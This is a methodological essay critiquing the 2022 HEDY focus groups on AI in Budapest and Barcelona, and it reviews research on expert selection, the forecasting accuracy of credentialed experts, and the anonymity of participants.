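Kollár, who asked the questions and helped interpret the answers, also taught the course from which the students volunteered. Students in that position may well prefer answers their teacher will like. The published account contains no proof that this happened, but some passages make it hard to rule out. Before reporting the students' views on machines that train other machines, the researchers mention that they often discuss a scale of machine autonomy in their teaching. The students said that such machines must learn basic values derived from Asimov's laws, which the senior group had praised in a session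 with the same moderators two days earlier.

In another passage, the students disagreed about what AI should learn. Some wanted it to study the whole of human history, some wanted an advisory board to select what it needs for humane decisions, and others thought it should learn to tell good from evil. The researchers write that "we" closed the debate with a consensus, which combined the whole of history with the difference between good and evil and left out the advisory board. It is unclear how much of that agreement came from the students.

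The conclusion that the students were emotional and the seniors rational doesn't hold for every topic. On military AI, the seniors talked about law and proportionality, while the students discussed engineering. The students argued that sending robots to fight robots would not solve much, because an enemy can cut the link between a robot and its operator, electromagnetic pulse weapons can disable the robots, and the side with the better technology may win anyway. They also pointed out that armies had no rules of engagement for autonomous vehicles and humanoid soldiers.

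One student imagined a friendly household robot that would defend a family from a burglar with no more force than necessary, the same principle of proportionate force that the seniors applied to war. Another suggested that the robot could tell from a rising pulse that the person in its care was in danger, although a child's pulse also rises during a game of tag.

The researchers could have separated these influences with some planning and little expense. They could have met both groups on Zoom, asked them the same warm-up questions and found a moderator who taught none of the participants. To separate age from expertise, they would also have needed young professionals and older newcomers. The groups' overlap at age 28 doesn't help, because the paper rarely indicates who said what.

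This criticism applies less to the similarities between the groups than to the differences. Both groups worried about jobs despite differing in age, setting and recording, so none of these alone is likely to explain the worry. However, the groups shared the same moderators, main questions, university and week, any of which could have produced the agreement. The Budapest groups do show that participants did not need to be senior to make the senior group's most prominent social prediction.

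### Experts and non-experts in Barcelona

A pair of groups in Barcelona avoided most of these problems. In *Artificial Intelligence in Governance*, Angulo Bahón, Careglio and colleagues (2022) describe discussions they held in February 2022 about using AI to make decisions in governments or companies. One group had nine experts, seven men and two women aged 35 to 70. The other had seven men and three women aged 22 to 70, who were interested in technology but had no previous knowledge of AI. Both groups met in a room with audio and video recorders. Their ages overlapped widely and the share of men was similar, so expertise was a much larger part of the difference between them than in Budapest.

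The researchers used thematic analysis and chose themes for their relevance to the research question, regardless of how much of the discussion each theme took up. This is a legitimate choice because a single remark can be important, but it means that a long passage in the paper may rest on a short exchange.

The Budapest study compared two groups that were too different for a useful comparison. The Barcelona study had two suitable groups but, disappointingly, seldom compared them and reported most themes for both together.

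The experts did differ from the other groups in a few ways. They were especially worried that large companies were accumulating data and knowledge about people's behaviour beyond the reach of governments, which the researchers call the privatisation of governance. One expert wanted public institutions to audit companies such as Google and Netflix, as regulators audit banks. The experts also argued that nobody knew enough about the effects of AI to make permanent decisions about where to use it, so they proposed running small, controlled local trials and basing decisions on the results. They acknowledged that they lacked the knowledge of society and ethics to settle such questions alone. These points seem to come from experience, especially the proposal for trials, since the experts know how often technology behaves differently in use than in the laboratory.

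The paper's quotations might also suggest that non-experts think first about a person whom AI could harm, and experts about the institutions that build and control it. The paper prints sixteen quotations, eleven from experts and five from non-experts. Three of the non-experts' quotations are about courts, one is about a parent's worry over a 12-year-old's videos, and one is about a project to recognise women in burqas by their irises. The experts' quotations are mostly about companies, data and education.

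This is not strong evidence, though, because the researchers picked the quotations and the expert and non-expert labels are unreliable. One speaker objected to using statistics in parole decisions by pointing out that the tennis player Rafael Nadal had won when the statistics were against him. Angulo Bahón and colleagues attribute the remark to a non-expert, but Careglio and colleagues attribute it to an expert. The argument is weak, since an unlikely win does not show that the odds were wrong. A better objection, which the speaker may have had in mind, is that it is unfair to keep someone in prison because of what similar people have done.

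Sorting remarks by theme also hid a possible disagreement. One non-expert said that 90 per cent of court rulings are very simple and that algorithms could take over the less complicated ones, for example in commercial cases. Another said that AI should stay out of areas where its decisions greatly affect a person, such as the justice system. The two views may be compatible, since a dispute over an unpaid invoice usually affects a person much less than a parole hearing does. But the first remark appears under automation and the second under justice, and the paper doesn't compare them.

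### "Restrictive" and "disruptive" views

The main result of the Barcelona analysis is a distinction between two ideas of AI. In the restrictive view, AI is one more technology, and society can treat it like any other. In the disruptive view, it is a new kind of technology that marks an irreversible turning point. "Restrictive" here describes a narrow idea of what AI is, not a wish to restrict it.

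Under the restrictive view, AI may manage data, supply information and help to evaluate decisions, but people must always make the decisions that directly affect other people. Under the disruptive view, AI will enter every form of government anyway, so society has to assess the danger in each area by considering what would happen if the system were wrong. AI may then decide where an error would be trivial, but not where it could ruin someone's life.

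The two positions lead to the same answer about parole but differ on minor decisions that still affect people, such as a parking fine. The restrictive view requires a person to make these decisions, while the disruptive view, held by the people who found AI more momentous, could leave them to a machine.

Both quotations illustrating the distinction come from experts, so even specialists in one room disagreed about whether AI is fundamentally new. Angulo Bahón and colleagues call the two views complementary because each draws attention to different problems. The views are complementary in practical use, but they conflict as statements about the world, and a moderator could have asked what evidence would change each side's mind.

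The groups discussed risks in three fields in particular:

- In business, they saw a conflict between companies' profits and people's privacy and freedom.
- In communication, they worried about false news and about the "loop" in which social networks show users more of what they have already looked at, with children and young people most exposed.
- In health, they expected AI to improve diagnosis greatly and thought the benefits more important than the risks.

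They also complained that stories about what AI might one day do had little to do with its abilities at the time. They thought these stories frightened the public with catastrophes and made it harder to debate who is responsible for an AI-assisted decision. The Budapest students had made a similar complaint about films, but later voiced the same fears themselves.

### Would similar studies agree?

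Angulo Bahón and colleagues acknowledge two limits. Their findings show which arguments people make, but not how many people make them. The participants were also too similar, since most of the experts were academics and the non-experts had degrees. They add that other similar studies "are likely to reach the same conclusions" because they compared the participants' opinions with the published literature.

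The Budapest groups offer a partial test because they met in the same month as part of the same project. The table shows which subjects participants raised, according to the published accounts.

| Subject | Barcelona groups | Budapest seniors | Budapest students |
|---|---|---|---|
| The public must learn about AI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Powerful groups may misuse AI | Yes, mainly companies | Yes, interest groups | Yes, politicians |
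| People should keep control of grave decisions | Yes | Yes, in war | Yes |
| Job losses | No | Yes | Yes |
| Biased data | Yes | Yes, but only in the authors' summary | Yes, but only in the authors' summary |
| Automated court decisions | Yes | No | No |
| Military AI | No | Yes | Yes |
| AI escaping human control | No | Barely | Yes |

The groups agreed that people should be taught about AI and that the powerful should not misuse it, but it would be hard to find an educated group in Europe that disagreed with such general statements. On particular dangers other than biased data, they disagreed, or at least talked about different things. A government that relied only on the Barcelona paper would prepare for automated court decisions and unaccountable companies, whereas the Budapest papers would lead it to prepare for unemployment and military AI.

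Much of this difference comes from the questions. The Barcelona researchers asked about governance, while the Budapest moderators asked the students specifically about military robots. A second study that asked the same governance questions might match the Barcelona results more closely. The comparison therefore does not refute Angulo Bahón and colleagues, but it shows that their claim depends heavily on what counts as "similar".

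Their reason for confidence is weak in any case. If participants repeat what is already in the literature, their opinions are familiar, but another group might not choose the same ones from the hundreds in print. A proper test would be to write down the expected themes before the next group meets, then have someone who has not seen the list analyse the transcript.

The project's summary makes the agreement look stronger than it was. In the conclusions, a chapter written by the Barcelona university, Careglio and colleagues present the restrictive and disruptive views as a finding from both the literature and the conversations across the project. The accounts of the Hungarian, German, Portuguese and Bulgarian groups don't use the distinction. One could sort their remarks under the two headings afterwards, but the headings are broad enough to fit almost anything people say about a new technology.

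### The German, Bulgarian and Portuguese groups

The three remaining pairs are useful mainly because they show how inconsistent the contrasts are, and the Bulgarian pair is the most striking. Six experts, who met on Microsoft Teams, named a possible loss of human control over AI as its main disadvantage and complained of a lack of research on how far people can control it. Fifteen students, who met in person, talked about unemployment, loneliness and becoming too used to convenience. In the published summary, they do not raise loss of control. In Budapest, by contrast, the students feared a runaway machine and the experts hardly mentioned one. The Bulgarian result makes it hard to attribute that fear to youth or inexperience.

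The Bulgarian student group, with fifteen people, was also larger than the textbooks recommend. About 40 per cent of the students said they needed AI in their lives, and 25 per cent saw no need for it. Counts would have been clearer than percentages, because 25 per cent of fifteen is 3.75, so either the figures are rounded or some students didn't answer.

The German partner held two discussions of AI in business in the same format, on Zoom, one with seven experts and the other with seven master's students. The experts were all men, and the expertise of some was doubtful. Only half had a long history with AI, and those who did not work with it directly said that they came across it every day, which anyone with a smartphone could say. Still, this pair comes closest to the contrast one would hope for, in which people who have only used a system can report that it failed and specialists can sometimes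 explain why. The students complained about chatbots that could not solve their problems until a real person took over. One of the experts explained that such systems go wrong when they are trained on false or racially biased material, and added that people often cannot tell why a system reached its decision. Both groups ended with the same advice, to leave important decisions to people and to teach AI in schools.

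In Portugal, the planned expert group never met because the experts' schedules conflicted, so nine of them answered a questionnaire instead (Alves Moreira and Jakobi, 2022, *Expert and non-expert perspectives on AI's impact on skills and competencies*). Five master's students or recent graduates, four of them with a background in psychology, held an online discussion of about an hour. Their guide had eight questions, roughly a third as many as the Budapest guide, which left more room for conversation.

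Alves Moreira and Jakobi report that only the experts expected some office and professional jobs to disappear, and that only they named skills that were becoming obsolete. This difference may reflect the questions rather than expertise. The experts had separate written questions about jobs that were disappearing, changing and appearing, and about obsolete and useful skills, and were asked to write as much as possible. The students had one combined question about jobs and another about skills, and people often answer only one half of a double question. The students also named some office and professional jobs. They mentioned bank tellers, and Careglio and colleagues report that the students expected jobs in surgery to become obsolete.

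In the questionnaire, the Portuguese experts listed lawyers, translators, tax consultants and recruiters among the jobs that AI was replacing. The Budapest senior group had missed these jobs and saw older workers with little training as the clear losers. Two sets of experts in one project thus gave different answers about whose work is at risk. If the project had held only one of these sessions, readers could have mistaken its answer for the view of experts in general.

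Alves Moreira and Jakobi concede that they lost the interaction between the experts, but see little reason to think that a discussion would have changed anyone's opinion. They may be right, but a discussion can also clarify what people mean. Some of the experts wrote that jobs were changing rapidly and others that the change would not happen overnight. In a group, somebody could have asked how many years each of them meant, and they might have found that they agreed.

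### Few successors

Focus groups in which AI specialists discuss the technology's dangers or long-term future are still rare. From 2024 to 2026, researchers more often used the method with people who work with AI in other professions or are affected by it, such as university teachers, students and administrators. These groups can describe how AI is changing a classroom or an office, but they were not set up to show what AI specialists expect. The HEDY groups of 2022 are still among the few paired discussions that cover specialists' expectations, and all of them took place before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 made AI a familiar tool for both students and experts.

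## Choosing senior experts by credentials and affiliations

The eight people on the Budapest call counted as senior experts because they had met conditions that Heitlerné Lehoczky and Kollár set in advance. Each of them needed:

- a degree;
- membership of at least one of six professional or scientific bodies;
- at least five years' work in a relevant field;
- at least three papers in refereed journals, where other specialists review a paper before the editors accept it;
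- at least three talks at professional or scientific conferences.

The relevant fields were AI, digital society, relations between people and robots, and Industry 4.0, a common name for manufacturing with networked machines. The work, papers and talks all had to be connected with these. The six bodies were:

- Óbuda University's Artificial Intelligence Workshop;
- Hungary's Artificial Intelligence Coalition;
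- the AI section of a scientific association for telecommunications and computing;
- a national association of human-resources professionals;
- the electronics, informatics and robotics section of the Hungarian military science association;
- the public body of the Hungarian Academy of Sciences, which scholars with a doctorate can join whatever their subject.

Heitlerné Lehoczky and Kollár call these conditions much stricter than the usual selection for a focus group. The conditions do demand more than those of a market researcher, who may only need people who have bought a certain brand of coffee. But they require more experience with publishing than with AI. "Digital society" could include almost any research on life with computers, so a person can qualify without having worked on an AI system.

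The eight experts had degrees in engineering, computing, economics, psychology and sociology, often in more than one of these fields. Three held doctorates, in economics, military engineering and security science. Three worked for the state and five in the private sector, though two of the five also advised on state projects. These details don't show what work on AI each of them had done.

In Barcelona, Angulo Bahón and colleagues used a shorter definition. Their experts needed a degree, five years' work in one of the same four fields and three published "scientific or professional" articles. They did not have to belong to an organisation or have given talks.

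Most of the Barcelona experts were academics, while none of the eight Budapest experts seems to have had a university as their main employer, although several taught part-time. This was despite the Budapest conditions, which included refereed papers and conference talks and so seemed more likely to produce an academic group. Screening criteria only determine who is eligible, and researchers then choose whom to invite from a much larger number of people. The six Barcelona researchers all worked at universities and probably knew more academics than engineers in industry.

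### Three imaginary candidates

Three invented candidates show whom the two sets of criteria would admit.

| Candidate | Budapest | Barcelona |
|---|---|---|
| An engineer with a master's degree who has spent nine years building fraud-detection software for a bank. She belongs to the AI Coalition, but her employer forbids her to publish or speak about her work. | Excluded | Excluded |
| A sociologist with a doctorate who has studied teenagers' use of social media for six years. He belongs to the Academy's public body and has published four refereed papers and given many talks, but has never worked with an AI system. | Admitted | Admitted |
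| A Hungarian computer scientist who has worked on AI safety for a London company for seven years. She has presented five refereed papers at international conferences, but belongs to none of the six bodies. | Excluded | Admitted |

A group discussing malfunctioning AI needs someone like the engineer, because she knows how often the software wrongly flags honest customers and what the bank's staff do when it raises more alarms than they can check. Under the Barcelona rules, she could qualify by writing three articles for a trade magazine, if her employer relented, but writing them would not teach her any more about fraud detection.

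The sociologist would be useful in a discussion of how AI affects young people. But his opinion on whether machines will become cleverer than people would also appear in the report as a senior AI expert's opinion.

The computer scientist fails the Budapest test because she lacks the membership and her conference papers don't count as journal papers. Researchers in her field publish much of their best work at refereed conferences, so the requirement of three journal papers suits economics or military science better than it suits machine learning.

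Asking for publications still has some advantages. People who write and give talks have practice explaining their work, and others have been able to criticise their published papers. The Budapest researchers had another reason to want firm criteria, since their participants stayed anonymous and readers could not look them up and judge for themselves.

### Nine ways to become an expert in Hungary

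The Budapest criteria follow advice on choosing experts that Kollár had published in 2018. Early in the previous year, Kollár had spent three months finding out whom Hungarians call an expert, or *szakértő*. This involved searching the web, browsing the sites of universities and public bodies, and contacting 27 experts, some of them personal acquaintances. Kollár concluded that there were nine ways to become one:

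1. Call yourself an expert. Kollár thought that a well-dressed impostor with a website full of false references had a good chance of getting away with it.
2. Appear in the media as one.
3. Have a client or employer treat you as one.
4. Take a course that leads to a certificate with "expert" in its name. Some courses last two years and others two days.
5. Get certified by a professional association or chamber, which typically wants a degree, several years' practice and recommendations from two experts.
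6. Work as an expert for a professional or non-profit organisation.
7. Work as an expert in a government institute, such as a forensic laboratory.
8. Meet the legal requirements for an official register. Court experts, for example, need at least five years' practice and must pass an examination in law.
9. Satisfy a researcher who is looking for experts.

Kollár wrote that a researcher would ideally choose mainly from people certified by a professional association, staff of government institutes and people on official registers. Someone other than the researcher has checked the competence of all these people. But Kollár had found too few of them for earlier studies and had instead used experts "qualified by the researcher", a label Kollár compared to those that journalists and clients give.

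The Budapest seniors were experts of this kind, since Heitlerné Lehoczky and Kollár set the conditions and decided who met them. Membership in the six bodies adds some outside confirmation, but joining an association is usually easier than getting its certificate. Only two of the eight are described as an association's own experts, one by the human-resources association and the other by the military science association.

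Kollár's advice went further than checking credentials. It included four ways to measure a candidate's competence:

- The researcher scores the candidate's education and experience from 1 to 5, the candidate rates their own knowledge on the same scale, and the researcher multiplies the two. An engineer who scores 4 and rates herself 3 gets 12 points out of 25.
- The researcher divides the number of the candidate's past forecasts that came true by the number they made. Someone who was right 12 times out of 20 scores 0.6.
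- The candidates each name the three to five colleagues who know most about the subject.
- The researcher sets one or two tasks and marks the results.

Kollár considered it impractical to judge candidates by their past forecasts, because finding and checking them all would take too long. A candidate can also get a perfect score by predicting only the obvious. For focus groups, Kollár thought a minimum standard or one or two test tasks would be enough, since the group's opinion matters more than any one member's. The Budapest researchers set a minimum standard and report no test.

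They also report no attempt to balance the group, although Kollár had recommended listing the topics that a problem touches and deciding how many experts each one needs. This is more useful than most of the scoring methods. For the future of AI, the list might include model training, business adoption, employment, law and warfare. The Budapest criteria contain no such quotas, so they would have allowed a group of eight military engineers.

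### Recruiting from the organisers' own circle

Kollár led the Artificial Intelligence Workshop, one of the six qualifying bodies, and Heitlerné Lehoczky was a member. The two organisers could therefore count membership of their own group as partial evidence of expertise. They don't report how many of the eight experts on the call belonged to the workshop, how many people they invited or how many declined.

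The workshop's stated aims include making recommendations for a world based on ethical AI, so people who think such recommendations are useless are unlikely to join. The senior group approved of international ethics guidelines, and the researchers approved of the group's attitude. If many of the participants came from the workshop, the group and the researchers may already have agreed before the Zoom discussion began, which could have influenced the results.

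The other bodies may have influenced the choice of topics. The senior group talked at length about jobs and weapons, which are likely interests for members of a human-resources association and a military science association. The moderators' questions matter too, but a group that included a military engineer and someone who worked in national security was likely to have something to say about war.

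Recruiting acquaintances also has advantages. Senior people are more likely to give up an evening for someone they know, and those who work for the state may talk more freely to a moderator they trust. An open call for participants might have produced a more varied group, but it might not have attracted any state employees.

People recruited this way don't necessarily have worse judgement either. Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, asked 76 people to estimate future conditions on Australia's Great Barrier Reef, such as water temperature and the density of a coral-eating starfish. They had found 30 of them through their own professional networks and the rest through a conference, recommendations, word of mouth and contacts made while writing the questions. The source of recruitment made no clear difference to how close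 the estimates came to the real figures.

That result is reassuring about factual estimates, but it doesn't settle the matter for a focus group. Thirty acquaintances can estimate sea temperature as accurately as thirty strangers and still have a narrower range of opinions about how to respond to rising temperatures.

### One questionnaire, four communities

A survey from 2012 and 2013 gives a better idea of how much the choice of community can matter. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, sent the same short questionnaire to four groups:

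- participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, which Müller had organised in Thessaloniki in 2011;
- participants in two Oxford conferences on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's, one of which Müller and Bostrom had organised and the other hosted;
- members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, all published researchers;
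- the 100 most cited living authors in AI.

They defined "high-level machine intelligence" as AI that can do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person, and asked respondents when it would have a 50 per cent chance of existing. Respondents then had to assume that it would exist at some point and estimate how likely it was to lead within 30 years to superintelligence, here meaning machines that greatly surpass every person in most professions. On the same assumption, they estimated how likely the long-run effect on humanity was to be "extremely bad", which the questionnaire equated with an existential catastrophe.

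| Group | Replies | Year with a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (median) | Chance of superintelligence within 30 years after that (median) | Chance of an extremely bad outcome (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and theory conference | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 60% | 18% |
| AGI conferences | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 90% | 24% |
| Greek association | 26 of 250 | 2050 | 55% | 6% |
| Most cited authors | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 50% | 8% |
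| All | 170 of 549 | 2040 | 75% | 18% |

The groups' estimated dates for high-level machine intelligence were only ten years apart. The AGI group's average estimate of the chance of catastrophe was four times that of the Greek association. The groups differed even more about whether copying a whole human brain in software was one of the most promising routes to high-level machine intelligence. In the AGI group, 46 per cent chose this approach, but none of the most cited authors did.

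The figures for all respondents depend heavily on who replied. People from the AGI conferences made up 20 per cent of those invited but 42 per cent of those who replied. If each of the four groups had counted equally, the average chance of an extremely bad outcome would have been 14 per cent instead of 18. Müller and Bostrom suggest that response rates differed because the conference participants knew who was writing to them, while most people in the other two groups probably did not.

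Some people refused on principle, including the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a well-known critic of AI who had been a main speaker in Thessaloniki. He replied, "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire." To check whether non-respondents were more sceptical, Müller and Bostrom chose 28 of them at random and pressed them by email to answer. Three did, and they gave no sign of expecting high-level machine intelligence later than the earlier respondents did. But three replies are very few, and anyone as determined as Dreyfus not to answer would still be missing.

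The survey does not show which community was right. The people at the AGI conferences may have been more worried because they had thought longer about the question, or they may have attended because they already believed that such machines were coming. Many people in all four groups could have met the Barcelona criteria, so a researcher could assemble eight well-qualified experts from an AGI conference, or eight from the Greek association, and get quite different impressions of what experts fear.

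### Do better credentials mean better judgement?

Kollár advised researchers to list their participants' degrees, experience and awards because impressive details give a report more weight. Readers probably do trust a report more when many of its participants have doctorates, so it matters whether people with better credentials judge more accurately.

In *Expert Status and Performance* (2011), Burgman, McBride and colleagues tested this with 123 experts on health, ecology and biosecurity (protecting people, animals and plants from pests and diseases). The experts were split among six workshops in Australia and New Zealand, each with 13 to 25 people. After brief introductions, they rated everyone in the room, including themselves, from 0 to 10 on how well each person would answer questions about their field. They then answered five to ten numerical questions whose answers the researchers could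 check against sources such as unpublished experiments and official databases. Finally, they saw each other's answers, discussed them and privately answered again.

The experts agreed closely about who was the most expert. People's ratings of themselves correlated with their colleagues' ratings of them at between 0.68 and 0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relation. The ratings rose with years of experience in every workshop, and in some also with publications or qualifications.

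The ratings were a poor guide to accuracy. Their correlation with accuracy ranged from −0.22 to 0.39 before the discussion and from −0.12 to 0.47 after it, where a positive number means that people with higher ratings were more accurate. None of the correlations was statistically significant, but the workshops were small, and in a group of 13 a correlation has to exceed about 0.55 to pass the usual test. The average over all six workshops, weighted by size, was about 0.18 in both rounds. Status may therefore have had some relationship to accuracy, but a correlation of 0.18 accounts for only about 3 per cent of the differences in accuracy.

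With one slight exception, each workshop's average answer after discussion was about as good as, or better than, the answers of its most highly rated member. Burgman and colleagues conclude that the only way to identify the best judges is to test them.

The Great Barrier Reef study reached a similar result with forecasts. Hemming and colleagues scored 13 forecasts and found no useful relation between accuracy and years of experience, self-rated knowledge, academic title or type of employer. Participants who were asked to recommend experts did not name the most accurate people in the study.

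Participants who had published at least one paper or technical report had a better sense of how uncertain their estimates were than the 22 who had published nothing. Publishing more than one made no further difference. This slightly supports asking experts whether they have published anything, but it doesn't support asking for three papers instead of one.

The same study suggests that recommendations may favour the wrong people. Participants recommended 85 men and 37 women as experts, but the women who took part were on average more accurate and less overconfident than the men. When the researchers adjusted everyone's estimates to ranges that should have contained the true figure 80 per cent of the time, the women's ranges contained it 81 per cent of the time and the men's 61 per cent, partly because the women gave wider ranges. Nobody knows whether this would hold for forecasts about AI,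 but it is a reason not to assume that the Budapest panel of seven men and one woman simply reflects who knows most.

### Tetlock's political experts

The future of AI depends on companies, governments and public opinion as well as on technology, so the psychologist Philip Tetlock's study of political forecasts is more relevant to it than research on starfish, reefs and diseases. According to Scientific American's *Journalist Chris Mooney Is Wrong, Again, about "Experts"*, the study covered 284 academics, officials and journalists and 28,000 predictions over two decades, on subjects such as wars, elections and economic collapses. Tetlock recorded experts' forecasts and waited to see whether they came true, a method Kollár thought too laborious.

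In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Tetlock compared the experts' forecasts with those of well-informed laypeople and with simple extrapolation from current trends. According to a summary in Cato Unbound, an online magazine, the average expert was only slightly more accurate than random guessing, and slightly less accurate than a rule that always predicted more of the same. The experts were also overconfident. Tetlock said in a Knowledge at Wharton interview (*Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*) that events they were 90 per cent sure of happened about 70 per cent of the time.

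Credentials again did not predict forecasting accuracy. *Foxes vs Hedgehogs*, a detailed discussion of the book, reports that education, years of experience, academic employment and access to classified information made no significant difference. Well-known experts did slightly worse than obscure ones. The best predictor was style of thinking. People who combine many ideas and doubt all of them, whom Tetlock called foxes, were more accurate than people who explain everything with one big idea, whom he called hedgehogs.

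Tetlock also had experts work through several detailed scenarios of the future before making forecasts, to try to open their minds. The hedgehogs dismissed the scenarios that did not fit their theory and did no better than before. The foxes took all the scenarios seriously and became less accurate, because they gave too much weight to unlikely events. Vivid scenarios can help people think of new possibilities, but they can also make those possibilities seem more likely than they are. This is a reason to be wary of treating a group's picture of the world in 2032 as a forecast.

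Some critics think the study makes experts look worse than they are. The economist Bryan Caplan objects in *My Defense of Experts Against the Leading Expert* that the questions were too hard for experts and too easy for random guessing. A study that leaves out the questions any specialist can answer leaves out much of what specialists know. Jason Collins points out in *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment* that the experts clearly beat one group, Berkeley undergraduates, whose forecasts were dreadful. So some knowledge of politics helped, but beyond a certain point more of it did not. Caplan's criticism is a reason to rate experts in general less harshly, but it is a weaker defense of credentials, since experts with more credentials faced the same sort of questions as those with fewer.

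Credentials can predict accuracy when they certify the skill in question. *Diagnostic accuracy differences in detecting wound maceration between humans and artificial intelligence* (2025) describes a test of how well people recognise maceration, the softening of skin that stays wet around a wound. People with a relevant formal qualification were right 85 per cent of the time, compared with 73 per cent for those with little work experience. The qualification made a significant difference, but years of work did not. Training in wound care presumably includes looking at wounds and learning from someone who knows the right answer. A computer science degree gives no comparable practice in forecasting the social effects of AI, because students don't spend ten years making forecasts and finding out which were wrong.

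Burgman and colleagues note that weather forecasters improve with experience because they learn the next day whether they were right. Some AI specialists learn almost as quickly whether a new model works, so their experience should be a better guide to what current systems can do than to what the world will be like in ten years.

### Knowing what to consider

Experts who forecast poorly can still be useful in a focus group if its purpose is to find out what a forecaster should take into account. Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton that political experts are very good at "posing insightful questions, imagining possible futures and sketching options", though they are not very good at forecasting. The political scientist Paul Quirk argues in *The trouble with experts* that experts have highly relevant information about many areas of policy and that Tetlock's methods severely underestimate its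 value.

The best defence of choosing people by their credentials is that they may know useful facts even when their forecasts are wrong, and a focus group can bring out those facts. Suppose a specialist in hospital software wrongly predicts that AI will read most X-rays by 2032. She may still be the only person in the room who knows that hospitals take years to buy new software, or that insurers may refuse to pay for a scan that no doctor has looked at. Someone else could use these facts to make a better forecast later.

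But the defence supports some of the Budapest conditions more than others. The specialist learned about hospitals and insurers by working with them, so it is sensible to require five years in the field. Three refereed papers are weaker evidence of such knowledge, and association membership is weaker still.

Tetlock, Burgman and Hemming scored people's answers and not their reasons, so their studies also don't test whether people with better credentials think of more or better considerations. Researchers could find out by having people with and without the credentials list what might affect an outcome, then asking judges to rate the lists without knowing who wrote them. The comparison groups in the HEDY project were a rough attempt at something similar, with mixed results.

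If a researcher wants to collect a range of considerations, variety among participants matters more than seniority. Eight people who attend the same meetings have probably heard the same arguments, so the eighth adds little to the first seven. The Budapest researchers could have kept the requirement of five years' work, accepted any solid evidence of first-hand experience instead of papers, and reserved a few places for people neither of them had met. They could also have published how they found each participant, as Hemming and colleagues did, with a count that identifies nobody.

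## Anonymity for experts who cannot speak for their employers

Reports on expert focus groups normally name the experts, according to Heitlerné Lehoczky and Kollár, but the Budapest seniors refused to be named. Several worked for the state and would have needed their institution's permission to make a statement under their own names. Workplace rules also restricted them to opinions that matched the institution's position. The experts had no time to ask for permission, and the researchers cared more about their personal views than their organisations' views, so the researchers published the opinions without names.

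Anonymity was a sensible choice, because asking employers for permission might have distorted the answers. If an official has to clear every remark with her ministry, researchers can name her, but they will be publishing the ministry's opinion instead of hers. However, if an employer bans personal opinions altogether, giving one anonymously still breaks the ban, and the official is relying on nobody finding out. Researchers who invite such people should tell them exactly how well they can protect their identities.

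The stated reasons don't obviously apply to the five participants who worked in the private sector. Withholding all eight names still made sense, because if the paper had named those five, readers would have known that every unnamed remark came from one of the three state employees.

The students were treated differently. The second part of the study, also by Heitlerné Lehoczky and Kollár, prints their full names, although it doesn't attach them to particular quotations. Students have no employer yet, but these five were preparing for careers in information security, and several of the senior participants mentioned that they had passed national security vetting. A remark that seems harmless at 22 could be awkward in a vetting interview. With only five names, a blind guess at who made a remark has a one in five chance of being right.

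### Who must not find out

Anonymity can mean four different things, depending on who must not learn the expert's identity.

| Hidden from | What a live video group can do | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Readers | Leave out names and employers, and describe participants in broad terms | The description or a quotation points to one person |
| The employer | The same, and meet outside working hours on private devices | Colleagues recognise an opinion or a story |
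| Other participants | Replace display names with numbers and turn off the cameras | People recognise a voice or a job |
| The researchers | Very little, unless someone else recruits the participants and checks their credentials | The moderators recognise a participant |

The Budapest seniors had the first protection and some of the second. They had little of the third, because they saw each other on screen and the moderators asked them to introduce themselves and describe their current work. They had none of the fourth, because the moderators had selected and invited them.

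An employer can identify an unnamed expert more easily than the public can because it knows more about the work the expert describes. Suppose a report quotes an unnamed engineer as saying that her company's chatbot gave customers wrong refund amounts for a week. Most readers learn only that such things happen, but her manager remembers the week and knows which four people worked on the problem.

A safety researcher who thinks her company might fire her for discussing AI risk with outsiders may decline to join a focus group even if the organisers promise to withhold her name. If she does join, the promise doesn't give her the right to share confidential information.

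Some people who discuss AI safety online have similar worries. In a discussion of *The number of burner accounts is too damn high*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, one contributor was alarmed by how many people said they posted anonymously to protect their careers. The contributor hoped these people were greatly exaggerating the danger. They may well have been, but exaggerated fears can keep people out of a focus group just as effectively.

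Researchers can hide participants' identities from each other by replacing names with numbers and keeping cameras off. However, participants would then not know whether an objection came from someone who had built such a system or from someone who had only read about it. Pseudonyms work better in written groups because there is no voice to recognise, though a description of someone's job can still identify them.

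Hiding participants' identities from the researchers as well would require a trusted third person to check credentials and pass on only pseudonyms. This could work in a written group, but follow-up questions would be slower, and participants would have to trust the third person instead of the researchers.

### Recordings and quotations

If a recording leaked, participants could be identified by their voices. Researchers can choose not to record, as the Budapest researchers did at the participants' request, but their account of the session will then be less reliable. They can also record and transcribe the session, remove identifying details from the transcript and delete the recording. Neither approach stops a participant from secretly recording the call on a phone.

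Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) describe a workable set of precautions for individual interviews in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. They interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and other organisations. All were anonymous by default and could skip questions. The interviewers recorded the calls, then replaced names with pseudonyms and institutions with general descriptions. Participants could review their quotations before publication.

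Letting participants review their own remarks is especially useful because they notice identifying details that researchers can't. An interviewer may see nothing revealing in "a glorified spreadsheet", but the speaker knows she says it at every staff meeting. But participants can also use the review to make a blunt remark bland. In a focus group, this can also damage someone else's contribution, since a sharp reply makes little sense without the remark that provoked it. Researchers can reduce the problem by asking participants to correct errors and mark identifying details, and by noting in the report if anyone withdrew a statement.

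### The Chatham House Rule

Many organisers of sensitive meetings use the Chatham House Rule, named after a London policy institute. Participants may use the information they receive, but may not reveal who said it, where the speaker works or who else took part. Chatham House's *Code of conduct* recommends the Rule for meetings where people may feel constrained by a perceived allegiance, such as to an employer or a government. The Budapest seniors fit that description. The organisers should record the agreement in writing and either read the Rule aloud or send it to everyone in advance, because some participants may not understand it.

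RFF's *Chatham House Rule*, an explanation by an American research institute, points out that the Rule makes the people who attended confidential, but not what they said. Suppose engineers from two rival AI companies take part in a group under the Rule, and one mentions that an expensive training method didn't work. The other may tell her colleagues not to bother with it, as long as she doesn't reveal who said so or where that person works.

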